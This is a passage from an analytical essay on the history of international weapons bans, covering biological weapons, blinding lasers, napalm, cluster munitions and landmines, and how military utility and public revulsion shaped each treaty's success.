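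People closer to the decision to launch nuclear weapons seem more cautious than the public. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, ran parallel experiments on the American public and on American military officers and strategists. The officers and strategists were significantly less willing to support nuclear use, and members of the public who knew or cared a lot about nuclear weapons answered more like the officers and strategists. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024), in *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, found a similar gap between British members of parliament and other citizens.

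These experiments are strong evidence against an absolute taboo among ordinary citizens. They are weaker evidence about leaders, since an officer may oppose a strike because it is abhorrent, would not work or could start a larger war.

### The American renunciation of biological weapons

The United States began developing biological weapons during the Second World War. In the 1960s, disease agents it released from aircraft over the Pacific infected monkeys on barges many miles downwind. By then the weapons could plainly cause mass casualties.

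In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. He ordered the destruction of the American stockpile and limited further research to defence, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce.

The Nixon administration had several reasons to renounce biological weapons. They were of little use in battle because germs take days to make soldiers ill, depend on the weather and may spread to people the attacker did not mean to infect. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Nixon was also facing protests against the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and the renunciation could improve the country's reputation with little loss of military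 power.

Another argument for giving up biological weapons was that they might be too useful to other countries. They were much cheaper than nuclear weapons, and further American research could show poorer states how to kill on a similar scale. The United States had little to gain from a new weapon of mass destruction and a good deal to lose if others acquired one.

### A convention without inspections

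Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, because negotiations on chemical weapons were making little progress. After some resistance, the Soviet Union agreed, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. It forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents except in types and amounts that have a peaceful or protective purpose. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver the agents. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited the use of biological weapons in war.

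The Biological Weapons Convention has no provision for routine inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Inspections would have been difficult because a laboratory making vaccines may need the same microbes and equipment as one making weapons. American officials also thought biological weapons had so little military value that cheating would not be very dangerous. This low perceived utility made the ban easy to accept but also left it without a means of enforcement.

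### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the convention. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation, but it had no right to inspect the plant. Western governments learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed.

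Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States that year, said that the Soviet military had planned to use its deadliest agents against distant cities in an all-out war. He also said he had believed the Americans were still running a secret programme. Without inspections, neither government could prove that it was complying. The convention had removed the threat of American biological retaliation, and secrecy protected the Soviet Union from other punishment for almost twenty years.

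Abhorrence of biological weapons may help explain why Soviet officials hid them so carefully, though it did not stop the government from making them. The Soviet Union displayed its nuclear missiles in parades, since a deterrent works only if the enemy knows about it. It could not display a biological arsenal without admitting that it was violating a treaty and preparing to spread disease.

### Low utility or a better substitute

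Low utility and the possession of nuclear weapons partly overlap as explanations for the ban on biological weapons. A country that can destroy a city in minutes with nuclear weapons gains less from a biological weapon that might take weeks and depends on the wind. This explains the American decision to give up biological weapons well. It also fits the later hesitation of Arab states without nuclear weapons to give up gas while Israel had them.

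The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads but still thought a huge biological weapons programme was worth the expense and the risk of discovery. Soviet and American officials evidently disagreed about how useful biological weapons were, although suspicion of a rival programme may explain part of the difference.

Nuclear weapons as a substitute also cannot explain why well over 150 countries without them joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Most had never had a biological weapons programme and gave up nothing they planned to use. Poor battlefield performance and the long-standing revulsion against poison and disease better explain why they joined. Iraq was an exception. It had signed but not yet ratified the convention when it filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the Gulf War of 1991. It did not use them against the American-led coalition,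 which included three nuclear powers.

Low utility in battle therefore best explains why so many states accepted the ban on biological weapons. Having nuclear weapons as a substitute helps explain why the United States renounced them first and asked for so little verification. Neither factor stopped the Soviet Union from keeping biological weapons despite the ban. States have shown much more restraint in using them, and none is known to have carried out a large-scale biological attack since Japan spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War. The convention only partly explains this restraint, because the Soviet Union kept its weapons and still did not use them.

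Scharre and Lamberth rank the ban among the most successful arms control agreements but acknowledge that some states have violated it. Their ranking is reasonable if success means that few countries have biological weapons, but it gives too little weight to the size of the Soviet violation. The US State Department has said in recent years that Russia and North Korea still have offensive programmes, which Russia denies.

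The convention still has no inspectors to settle such disputes. In 2001 its members were close to finishing a protocol on verification when the United States rejected the draft. That decision ended the negotiations, although Wan and colleagues blame the major powers in general. American officials argued that inspections would fail to catch determined cheats and could expose the secrets of drug companies and of American defensive research.

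## Blinding lasers

In October 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army was known to have used one in battle. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons cite this pre-emptive ban as a model more often than any other. Whether it is a good model depends on why states gave up the lasers. Many people found the weapon horrifying, and by 1995 the armies developing it had found little use for it.

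### Weapons aimed at the eye

Armies had long used lasers to measure distances and guide weapons. The same kind of beam can destroy an eye, because the eye focuses the light onto a tiny spot on the retina, making it about 100,000 times more intense. Binoculars and gunsights concentrate it further. Watts quotes a researcher, blinded in a laboratory accident, who heard "a distinct popping sound" as the laser caused an explosion at the back of his eyeball.

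Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) lists eight countries with reported laser weapon programmes, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Britain put a "laser dazzle sight" on some warships in the early 1980s and later withdrew it. American military intelligence thought it highly probable that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq War, so the ban may not have been entirely pre-emptive.

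By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on research and testing. It took two models to the Gulf War of 1991 but used neither. Its most advanced project was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which soldiers would mount on an M16 rifle. The US Army described it as a weapon against enemy optics, but also said it could burn out a human retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres).

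Human Rights Watch interviewed people who worked on these programmes and concluded that the weapons had very limited military utility. In a tank battle they would add little to long-range guided weapons. In smaller operations they were too heavy, expensive and unreliable, and a laser could hit a sniper's scope only from almost exactly the right angle. Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban, but the American record supports its conclusion, since the programmes had not fully fielded any system. Watts adds that other direct-fire weapons could reach every target a laser could, although wind and gravity do not deflect a laser beam.

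### The campaign and the American reversal

In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed that a Red Cross conference declare it illegal to use lasers against people. A few interested governments objected, and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), written by an ICRC lawyer, describes the four meetings of experts that the ICRC held between 1989 and 1991. Many officials readily accepted that the law should protect civilians but doubted that it should limit the injuries soldiers could suffer in combat. Lasers were an especially hard case because they were neither indiscriminate nor lethal.

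The ICRC had no victims of blinding lasers to show, so it put a picture of First World War soldiers blinded by gas on the cover of its 1994 brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?* The picture linked an unfamiliar weapon to one that people already abhorred, although most men blinded by mustard gas recovered their sight.

In spring 1995, the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser at an arms fair in the Philippines. According to the sales leaflet, one of the laser's main applications was to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. Doswald-Beck thinks the advertisement and the American plans to manufacture the LCMS helped the campaign, because governments could no longer dismiss blinding lasers as a distant prospect.

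In January 1995 the United States was the only country at the preparatory talks to oppose having a protocol at all. It changed its position within months:

- In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, which prompted a high-level review at the Pentagon.
- In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the secretary of defense, William Perry, in support of a ban.
- On 31 August the army awarded a $16.8 million contract for the first LCMS units. The next day Perry prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently and backed negotiations.
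- On 5 October, as delegates in Vienna agreed on the final wording, the Pentagon ordered the army to stop the LCMS programme.

The Pentagon said it hoped to stop the spread of a new and dangerous weapon. Experts at the ICRC's 1991 meeting had predicted that rich countries would keep their monopoly for 20 or 30 years at most. The ICRC expected mass-produced blinding lasers to cost no more than an ordinary rifle, although the army planned to pay at least $85,000 for each LCMS. An army official quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare* blamed the public stigma of laser weapons for the programme's end. Both explanations are plausible, but both would have mattered less if the army had found the weapon indispensable.

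### What the protocol leaves lawful

Article 1 of the protocol forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. During the negotiations, France took the phrase to mean designed only to blind, which would have exempted any weapon with a second function. The ICRC persuaded delegates to add that blinding need only be "one of their combat functions". The article also forbids states from transferring such weapons to anyone.

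The protocol bans the use and transfer of blinding laser weapons but not their production or stockpiling, and it has no system of verification. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them.

The protocol defines permanent blindness narrowly, as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, with vision worse than 20/200 "measured using both eyes". A person with 20/200 vision sees from 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees from 200. A specialist warned the delegates that this scale measures blurring and suits cataracts better than holes burned in the retina. The delegates kept it because it was the only internationally recognised measure. Read literally, the definition does not cover a laser that destroys one eye and leaves the other healthy.

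Most military lasers therefore remain lawful:

- **Rangefinders and target designators** may blind someone who happens to be in the beam, because the protocol exempts "incidental or collateral" blinding. Governments must take feasible precautions, such as training their troops.
- **Dazzlers** are lawful if their designers intend only a temporary loss of vision.
- **Lasers against optical equipment** are lawful too, and Article 1 protects only the naked eye and eyes with glasses or contact lenses. Doswald-Beck argues that this does not excuse aiming at a soldier with binoculars, since the beam would leave the binoculars intact and blind the person deliberately.
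- **High-energy lasers** for shooting down drones and missiles are designed to burn through the target and not to blind anyone.

Dazzlers are the hardest of these to regulate. A beam that dazzles at one distance can blind permanently at a shorter one, and in 1995 some experts doubted that anyone could build a laser whose effects were always temporary. An outsider examining the weapon may not be able to tell what its designers intended.

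### Why soldiers may kill but not blind

The protocol allows a soldier to shoot an enemy dead, or even burn him to death with a laser, but not to use a laser designed to blind him. American military lawyers attacked this distinction before it became law, in an opinion written by W. Hays Parks that appears in the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988). Parks argued that the laser was more humane than bullets and shell fragments, which also blind people and often kill them. He also thought it contradictory to let a laser rangefinder blind soldiers riding on a tank but forbid aiming a laser at a soldier walking ten metres away.

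The second objection is weak. The law on exploding bullets already draws a similar line between vehicles and individual soldiers. The tank riders' blindness is also a side effect of an attack on something else, as civilian deaths sometimes are.

The best answer to the first objection is that ordinary weapons do not usually kill the people they hit. Just Security's *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?* quotes ICRC figures showing that 60 percent of war casualties survive and fully recover. A soldier facing a rifle therefore has a fair chance of going home in good health, while one facing an effective blinding laser would probably be disabled for life. It is misleading to present the choice as one between blindness and certain death, and the ICRC adds that the law already forbids weapons that are certain to kill.

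Human Rights Watch also argues that armies would use the laser to blind soldiers so that they are easier to shoot and kill. This undermines the claim that the laser is humane, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument about lifelong disability, because many of the victims would not survive.

Just Security accuses the ICRC of writing as though a blind person's life had little value. The criticism is fair for some of the ICRC's language, which described blind people as virtually unable to work or function independently. But the ban can be justified without claiming that blindness is worse than death, because a dazzler can serve much the same purpose, which makes permanent blindness needless. The doubts about dazzlers matter because this argument depends on their working safely.

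### Whether the ban has held

The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* had 104 parties in 2015, by Watts's count, and a later United Nations record lists 109. The United States, China and Russia have all joined. Iran, North Korea and South Korea were among the states that had not joined in 2015.

By December 2026, no state was known to have used in war a laser designed to blind people permanently. But there were early doubts about whether governments were complying with the spirit of the ban. Just before the protocol entered into force, Human Rights Watch warned in *HRW Questions US Laser Programs Blinding Laser Weapon Ban Becomes International Law* (1998) that the Pentagon seemed to be turning cancelled blinding weapons into dazzlers.

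More recent accusations mostly concern lasers pointed at crews in peacetime. In 2018 the United States said that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured the eyes of two American airmen. In 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding sailors with a laser near a disputed reef. China denied both accusations. In November 2025 Britain said that a Russian ship, the *Yantar*, had directed lasers at the pilots of a surveillance aircraft. If the accusations are true, these acts were dangerous, but none is known to have permanently blinded anyone or involved a weapon designed to do so.

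High-energy lasers are spreading. The US Navy put a $40 million laser on the USS *Ponce* in 2014 to shoot at aircraft and small boats, and Israel's forces received their first operational Iron Beam air-defence laser in December 2025. As these weapons become more common, they may blind more pilots and bystanders without anyone breaking the protocol.

The stigma seems to discourage more than the treaty prohibits. The US Navy's head of research said that the *Ponce*'s crew would not aim the laser directly at people, and he wrongly believed that the law required this. The Pentagon had also cancelled the LCMS even though army lawyers thought that a ban on blinding weapons would not cover it. The ban on blinding lasers is better evidence of restraint than the ban on undetectable fragments, because the United States and China had weapons close to production and stopped. But governments have had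 little temptation to use blinding lasers, and one that secretly kept them would be hard to catch.

### How uncertainty affects an early ban

Governments considering a pre-emptive ban have to guess how useful the weapon will be, which can make a ban harder to agree on. Officials may hope for a decisive advantage that never arrives, while campaigners have no victims to point to. Drafters may also describe the weapon wrongly and ban too much or too little.

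Uncertainty about a weapon's utility can also help a ban, because no army yet depends on the weapon and governments do not know who would gain most from it. Even states that think the weapon would be very useful may support a ban if they expect to lose from its adoption. Britain refused to renounce bombing from balloons in 1899, but by 1907 it feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy and supported renewing the ban. France, Germany and Italy were further ahead in aviation and opposed renewal.

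A ban is fragile if states adopt it before they know how useful the weapon is, as the failure of the 1899 promise not to use gas shells showed. By 1995, in contrast, two decades of research had answered many of the questions about blinding lasers, and there was evidence that their military utility was low. The weapon was close enough to production for delegates to take it seriously, but it was not yet in general use and no army relied on it.

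An early ban that fails may still help later negotiators, as the rule on gas shells did in 1925. That is a reason to try, although a failed ban does little for the people it was meant to protect, and later success is not guaranteed.

### The dispute over the precedent

In November 2015 Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, written with a Harvard Law School clinic, urged CCW members to ban autonomous weapons as they had banned blinding lasers. It said both weapons offended public conscience, could spread to terrorists and repressive governments, and raised legal questions that a specific treaty could settle. Governments had also worried in 1995 about losing useful lasers, but the protocol protected rangefinding, guidance and civilian uses such as eye surgery. Human Rights Watch argued that a ban on autonomous weapons could likewise spare civilian robots and remotely controlled drones.

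Crootof replied later that month that the laser ban had succeeded because it was narrow and states lost little by it. They knew exactly what they were giving up, and they kept dazzlers and every other useful kind of laser. She considered autonomous weapons uniquely effective where a person could not survive or react fast enough, and noted that armies already used some. States had not agreed which systems a ban would cover, and violations would be hard to detect because autonomy is largely hidden. She found that only one of her twelve conditions for a successful ban, an active civil society campaign, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

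Human Rights Watch had anticipated part of this criticism. It acknowledged that blinding lasers would not have transformed war, whereas autonomous weapons, a much broader class, might. It thought this made a ban on autonomous weapons more urgent, because they could set off an arms race and harm far more civilians than blinding lasers.

That is a good argument for wanting a ban, but it does not address Crootof's doubt that states would accept one. Governments will be reluctant to give up a weapon that could transform war. The campaigners have a stronger argument when they say that a ban can single out one function of a widely used technology, since the 1995 protocol did that. However, the protocol succeeded in banning a function that armies could do without, while a ban on all autonomous weapons would cover many that they want to keep.

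## Napalm and cluster munitions

Unlike blinding lasers, napalm and cluster munitions were already standard weapons when governments began to discuss banning them. American forces used both on a huge scale in the Vietnam War. Napalm is thickened petrol that sticks to whatever it hits and keeps burning. A cluster munition scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs, called submunitions. In 1974 Sweden and six other states proposed banning both weapons. The CCW restricted napalm and other incendiary weapons in 1980 but did not cover cluster munitions, which a separate treaty banned in 2008.

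### Why napalm drew the protests

Napalm and cluster munitions both cause terrible injuries and killed many civilians in Vietnam. *Salience and the emergence of international norms* (Rosert, 2018) attributes their different fates to salience, the amount of attention an issue receives. Rosert analysed coverage in the New York Times and the Guardian from 1945 to 1980 and found that napalm received 7.3 times as much attention as cluster munitions. The newspapers mentioned 14 times as many protests and similar events about napalm as about cluster munitions, and eight times as many statements condemning someone for using, making or selling it.

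Napalm drew public attention before cluster munitions did, because of the Korean War. Newspapers reported its use almost daily for nearly two years without explaining what it did. In March 1952, the Guardian described in detail a person burned by napalm, and churches and civic groups protested. Interest faded after the war but revived quickly during the Vietnam War. In both wars the attention came before the protests, which supports Rosert's view that the attention helped cause them.

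Napalm's effects were also easy to imagine because it burned people. Articles about napalm described burns, while articles about cluster munitions called them destructive but rarely mentioned particular wounds. An American pilot said, "People have this thing about being burned to death." The famous photograph of children fleeing a napalm attack at Trang Bang reinforced this horror, but it was taken in 1972, after the largest protests, so it cannot have started the movement.

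Diplomats followed the public in paying more attention to napalm than to cluster munitions. The UN secretary-general published a report on napalm and other incendiaries in 1972 but none on cluster munitions. When the proposal to ban cluster munitions met resistance at talks in 1976, its sponsors turned to subjects on which agreement looked more likely. Soon only Mexico was still asking for a cluster munitions ban. The United States gave way on incendiaries in the last days of the 1980 conference, and the Soviet Union followed.

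### What the incendiary protocol allows

The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons protects civilians but does not ban the use of incendiaries against soldiers. It forbids armies to attack civilians with incendiaries or to drop incendiaries from aircraft on a military target in a concentration of civilians. Incendiaries fired from the ground are lawful against such a target only if it is clearly separated from the civilians and the attacker takes precautions. The protocol also protects forests, unless the enemy is using them for cover.

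Watts explains that armies wanted to keep that option because flamethrowers and similar weapons can reach around corners and into bunkers and caves, which few other weapons can do. He reads the protocol as a sign that states still considered incendiaries effective, despite strong medical evidence of the suffering they cause. Burns are as painful for soldiers as for civilians, so a protocol based on revulsion at burning would have protected both.

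Public attention therefore helps explain why states adopted a protocol on incendiaries, and military utility helps explain why it was so limited. Rosert rules out the idea that states only regulate obsolete weapons, because American forces had used both napalm and cluster munitions heavily in Vietnam and opponents of a ban presented studies showing that incendiaries worked better than the alternatives. But this evidence does not show that governments valued the two weapons equally, and some of the resistance to a ban on cluster munitions may have come from armies that expected to need them more than napalm.

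The same conference completely banned undetectable fragments, although banning them had never been a popular cause. This is consistent with Rosert's theory, which predicts that attention matters most when governments resist a rule. Public pressure may be unnecessary to ban a weapon with little military utility, and may lead to only a partial rule on a weapon with high utility.

Napalm's stigma is stronger than the protocol. Rosert describes a strong social norm against it, but also cites Human Rights Watch's count of at least 16 conflicts since 1980 in which armies used incendiary weapons. Rosert treats the criticism that followed as a sign of the norm's strength. That criticism shows that people still abhor the weapon, but it is weak evidence that armies are avoiding its use.

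### How cluster munitions work, and why duds matter

Artillery, rockets, missiles and aircraft can all deliver cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026) lists three American types: an artillery shell with 180 submunitions, a rocket with 644 and a ballistic missile with 950. Many are designed to damage vehicles as well as to kill people.

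Cluster munitions have clear military advantages because they spread explosive over a wide area. According to Watts, one can cover as much ground as dozens of ordinary munitions, so an air force needs fewer flights to attack a large target. Cluster munitions can also hit moving vehicles without precise aim. Pilots can use them to attack air defences without flying as low as they would need to fly to drop a single unguided bomb accurately.

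The width of the attack is dangerous for any civilians in the area. The other danger comes from duds, submunitions that fail to explode on landing but may do so years later when someone picks one up or hits it with a plough. About 590 of the rockets in the Turkish stockpile would scatter 380,000 submunitions. If 5 percent failed,

380,000 × 0.05 = 19,000

live submunitions would be left on the ground.

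The true failure rate is often hard to know. According to Human Rights Watch, the Pentagon reported a rate of 3 percent for the submunitions in one family of American artillery shells, while an earlier Army study had found 14 percent. Out of 380,000 submunitions, the lower rate would leave 11,400 duds and the higher rate 53,200.

In its 2006 war with Hezbollah, Israel fired as many as 4.6 million submunitions into southern Lebanon, according to Watts. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2014) reports that Israel fired most of its cluster munitions in the last three days, after the parties had agreed to a UN ceasefire, and that almost a million submunitions failed to explode. Together, these figures imply a failure rate of about one in five. By 2009 the duds had killed perhaps 265 civilians. Some of the submunitions had self-destruct devices, but a witness told a Canadian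 parliamentary committee that huge numbers of these had failed (transcript at openparliament.ca).

Duds make a cluster munition more abhorrent and less useful, because the army that fires it may have to cross the same ground. In its account of the Iraq war, Human Rights Watch noted that some American soldiers wanted an alternative for this reason after the 2003 invasion.

### The Oslo process

The war in Lebanon gave campaigners the public attention that cluster munitions had lacked in the 1970s. CCW members still could not agree on a ban. In 2003 they had adopted a protocol on unexploded weapons in general but rejected a rule against using cluster munitions on military targets among civilians. In 2006, 26 states proposed negotiating a protocol specifically on cluster munitions. When that proposal failed too, Norway announced that it would seek a treaty outside the CCW.

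The resulting negotiations, known as the Oslo process, followed the example of the campaign that produced the landmine treaty a decade earlier. Wan and colleagues, who favor the same approach to autonomous weapons, point to four differences from the CCW. Governments had to commit to a shared goal before negotiations began, they had a two-year deadline, no state had a veto, and campaign groups took part alongside governments. A two-thirds majority could adopt the text if delegates failed to reach consensus.

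Delegates agreed on the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008. It bans the use, possession and transfer of these weapons, and requires its parties to clear contaminated land and help victims.

The convention's definition of a cluster munition leaves out some advanced anti-tank weapons, often called sensor-fused weapons. To be exempt, a weapon must meet all of these conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
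- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and attack a single target;
- each has an electronic device that destroys it if it does not explode, and another that makes it harmless if that fails.

Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell, which releases two submunitions that search for armoured vehicles, is exempt. The conditions for exemption remove much of the danger to civilians, since a shell with two guided submunitions cannot cover a village or leave hundreds of duds in it. They also let armies that could afford such weapons keep one of the main military benefits of cluster munitions, destroying scattered tanks.

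Article 21 contains another concession, which Watts considers essential to the agreement. It allows parties to take part in military operations with countries that still use cluster munitions. NATO members could therefore join the convention and still fight alongside the United States.

The Pentagon continued to regard cluster munitions as a military necessity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2022). In 2008 it decided that after 2018 it would use only types with a failure rate of 1 percent or less. In 2017 it allowed commanders to use older types in extreme situations and dropped the deadline for replacing them.

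### Ukraine and the return of cluster munitions

Russia and Ukraine, neither of which has joined the convention, have both used cluster munitions since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Russia has fired them into cities, including one that hit Kyiv in August 2026 during a wider attack that reportedly killed at least 17 civilians (Human Rights Watch's *Russia Cluster Munition Attack on Kyiv a Potential War Crime* (2026)). Ukraine has used them largely against Russian troops on its own territory, where the duds will endanger its own citizens. Its willingness to accept that danger suggests it finds them very useful.

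Between July 2023 and October 2024 the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions at least seven times, bypassing its own moratorium on exporting them. Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026) notes that some shipments went through Germany, a party to the convention. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress that it was prepared to let Türkiye send Ukraine about 50,000 more shells, rockets and missiles, containing more than 10 million submunitions. Most of these weapons are shells of a type the US Army retired in 1994. Human Rights Watch called the plan dangerous because the weapons are old, inaccurate and unreliable. Euromaidan Press' *Türkiye wants to send Ukraine old US-made cluster munitions* counters that blocking such transfers would limit Ukraine's supply but not Russia's.

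The war in Ukraine shows a weakness in a ban that only one side's suppliers respect. Ukraine could not restrain Russia by forgoing cluster munitions, because Russia was already using them and had large stocks. Neither side had reason to stop in the expectation that the other would do the same.

The United States is also buying new cluster munitions for itself. It has reportedly agreed to pay an Israeli state-owned company at least $210 million for artillery shells. In December 2025 it voted for the first time against the UN General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the convention. Russia cast the only other vote against it, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026).

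Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025. It was the first country to withdraw from a humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), an annual report by a coalition of campaign groups. Lithuania borders Belarus and the Russian region of Kaliningrad, and the war in Ukraine had shown it what defending itself against Russia might involve. This raised the likely military utility of cluster munitions to Lithuania, although the injuries they cause were the same as before.

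### The latest casualty figures

The 2026 edition of the report counts at least 1,063 people killed or injured by cluster munitions in 2025, the second-highest annual total it has recorded (Humanity & Inclusion (2026)). The count for 2020 was 360, according to Scoop's *Civilian Casualties Rise, Despite Progress In Eliminating Cluster Bombs* (2021). At least 927 of the 2025 casualties were in Ukraine. Civilians made up 87 percent of the 2025 victims whose status was known. The casualty counts are probably too low, because many casualties go unreported.

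Mines Action Canada (2026) attributes 946 of the casualties to attacks and 117 to duds and other remnants. More reliable submunitions would therefore have prevented few of that year's recorded casualties, although they would reduce the danger in later years. The American 1 percent standard for duds does little to protect civilians who are nearby when the weapon lands.

Iran, Myanmar and Thailand also used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026). None of the three is a party to the convention. Researchers have not confirmed any use by its 112 parties since states adopted it. Cluster munitions were used in Mali, a party, in May 2026, but the researchers could not establish who used them.

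### Did the convention restrain anyone who needed the weapon?

The Convention on Cluster Munitions arguably restrained mainly states that had little need of the weapons. None of the 18 countries that still make them, or have not ruled out doing so, is a party to it. Many parties never had any. Parties in NATO could rely on the United States, which had them, much as countries under American nuclear protection could do without nuclear weapons of their own.

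But some parties gave up weapons they had paid for and used. Britain dropped 70 cluster bombs on Iraq in 2003 and joined the ban five years later. 42 parties have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions, about 17 times as many as in the proposed Turkish shipment. Some of that stock was probably old and due for replacement. Even so, governments would not have bought so much of it if they saw no use for it, and destroying it made the decision expensive to reverse.

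Some parties have also fought wars without any confirmed use of cluster munitions. Iraq, for example, joined the convention in 2013 and then fought Islamic State for years. That is real restraint, but cluster munitions are less useful against fighters hiding in towns than against an army advancing across open country.

The convention may also have influenced the United States, which as of February 2026 had not used cluster munitions in its own operations since 2009. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) says the country had benefited from the stigma against them. An equally plausible explanation for the lack of use is that American forces spent most of those years fighting insurgents and had accurate alternatives. Later in 2026, Israel, the United States or both were accused of using cluster munitions in Iran, but researchers could not verify the allegations, according to The National's *Wars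 in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026).

The convention has therefore restrained some states that did want the weapon, and its parties have so far complied with it. But no party has yet had to stop an invasion by a large mechanised army, which is when cluster munitions would be most valuable. The states that most fear such an invasion have generally kept the option of using them. Of the six NATO members that share a land border with Russia, only Norway, which started the Oslo process, is now a party.

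## Anti-personnel landmines

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, touches it or comes close. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty banning these mines, and by 2025 the treaty had 166 members. Five of them, all neighbours of Russia, left between December 2025 and February 2026 because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had persuaded their governments that they might need the weapon. The mines still caused the same injuries as in 1997, and most victims were still civilians. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment in the history of weapons bans, because perceived utility rose while the harm to civilians stayed much the same.

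### Rules that left mines lawful

The CCW's first protocol on mines, from 1980, restricted how armies could use them. Armies could not direct mines at civilians. In populated areas away from the fighting, they had to lay mines close to a military target or protect civilians with signs, fences or sentries. They had to record only the minefields they had planned in advance. The protocol did not cover civil wars, although the fighting in Angola, Cambodia and Mozambique was leaving some of the worst minefields in the world.

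CCW members tightened the rules in May 1996. The table compares both versions with the treaty that followed.

| | 1980 protocol | 1996 amendment | 1997 treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil wars | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Mines laid by hand | Allowed, with precautions in populated areas | Allowed if fenced, marked and guarded, or if they destroy and deactivate themselves | Banned |
| Mines scattered by aircraft or artillery | Allowed if the army records their location or they neutralise themselves | Allowed if they destroy and deactivate themselves | Banned |
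| Mines that detectors cannot find | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Stockpiling | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |

The 1996 standard for self-destruction allowed no more than 10 percent of mines to fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 to still work after 120 days. Some of the mines that failed to explode would go dead when their batteries ran out. Of 100,000 scattered mines that met this standard, up to 10,000 could be intact after a month and up to 100 could still maim someone after four months.

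States could delay meeting the standards on detection and self-destruction for nine years. They could also keep laying long-lived mines behind fences, and an army that lost the area to an enemy attack no longer had to maintain the fence. Like the rules for submarines, these required precautions that became harder to take as the fighting got worse. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) attributes the modest result to the need for consensus, since the states that used mines most would not agree to stricter rules.

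### The campaign against the mine's reputation

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. Several of them treated mine victims or cleared mines, and they publicised what they saw. A blast mine can tear off a foot and drive soil and scraps of shoe deep into the leg, so surgeons often have to amputate well above the wound. Red Cross surgeons published evidence of these injuries. In January 1997 Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through a minefield that was being cleared in Angola, which drew heavy press attention.

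Campaigners also disputed the mine's military value. In 1996 the ICRC published *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, in which Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier, examined 26 conflicts since 1940. He found no war in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. Minefields delayed an enemy only while troops watched them and could fire on anyone crossing, and they often injured the side that had laid them. Dozens of officers from many countries endorsed the conclusions. In April 1996, 15 retired American generals and admirals, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the Gulf War, told President Bill Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible.

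The ICRC favoured a ban, and its test was hard to pass, because few weapons decide a war on their own. But to support a ban, governments only had to accept that the mines added little to artillery, barbed wire and anti-tank mines, not that they were useless, and they could accept this more easily from officers than from aid workers. The campaigners argued about utility as well as suffering, which suggests they thought horror alone would not be enough.

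In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference of 50 states in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. Governments negotiated it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). When the United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, the other delegations refused. The United States did not join the treaty, and neither did Russia or China.

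The Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members "under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten. They may still use anti-vehicle mines and mines that a soldier sets off by remote control.

### What the treaty achieved

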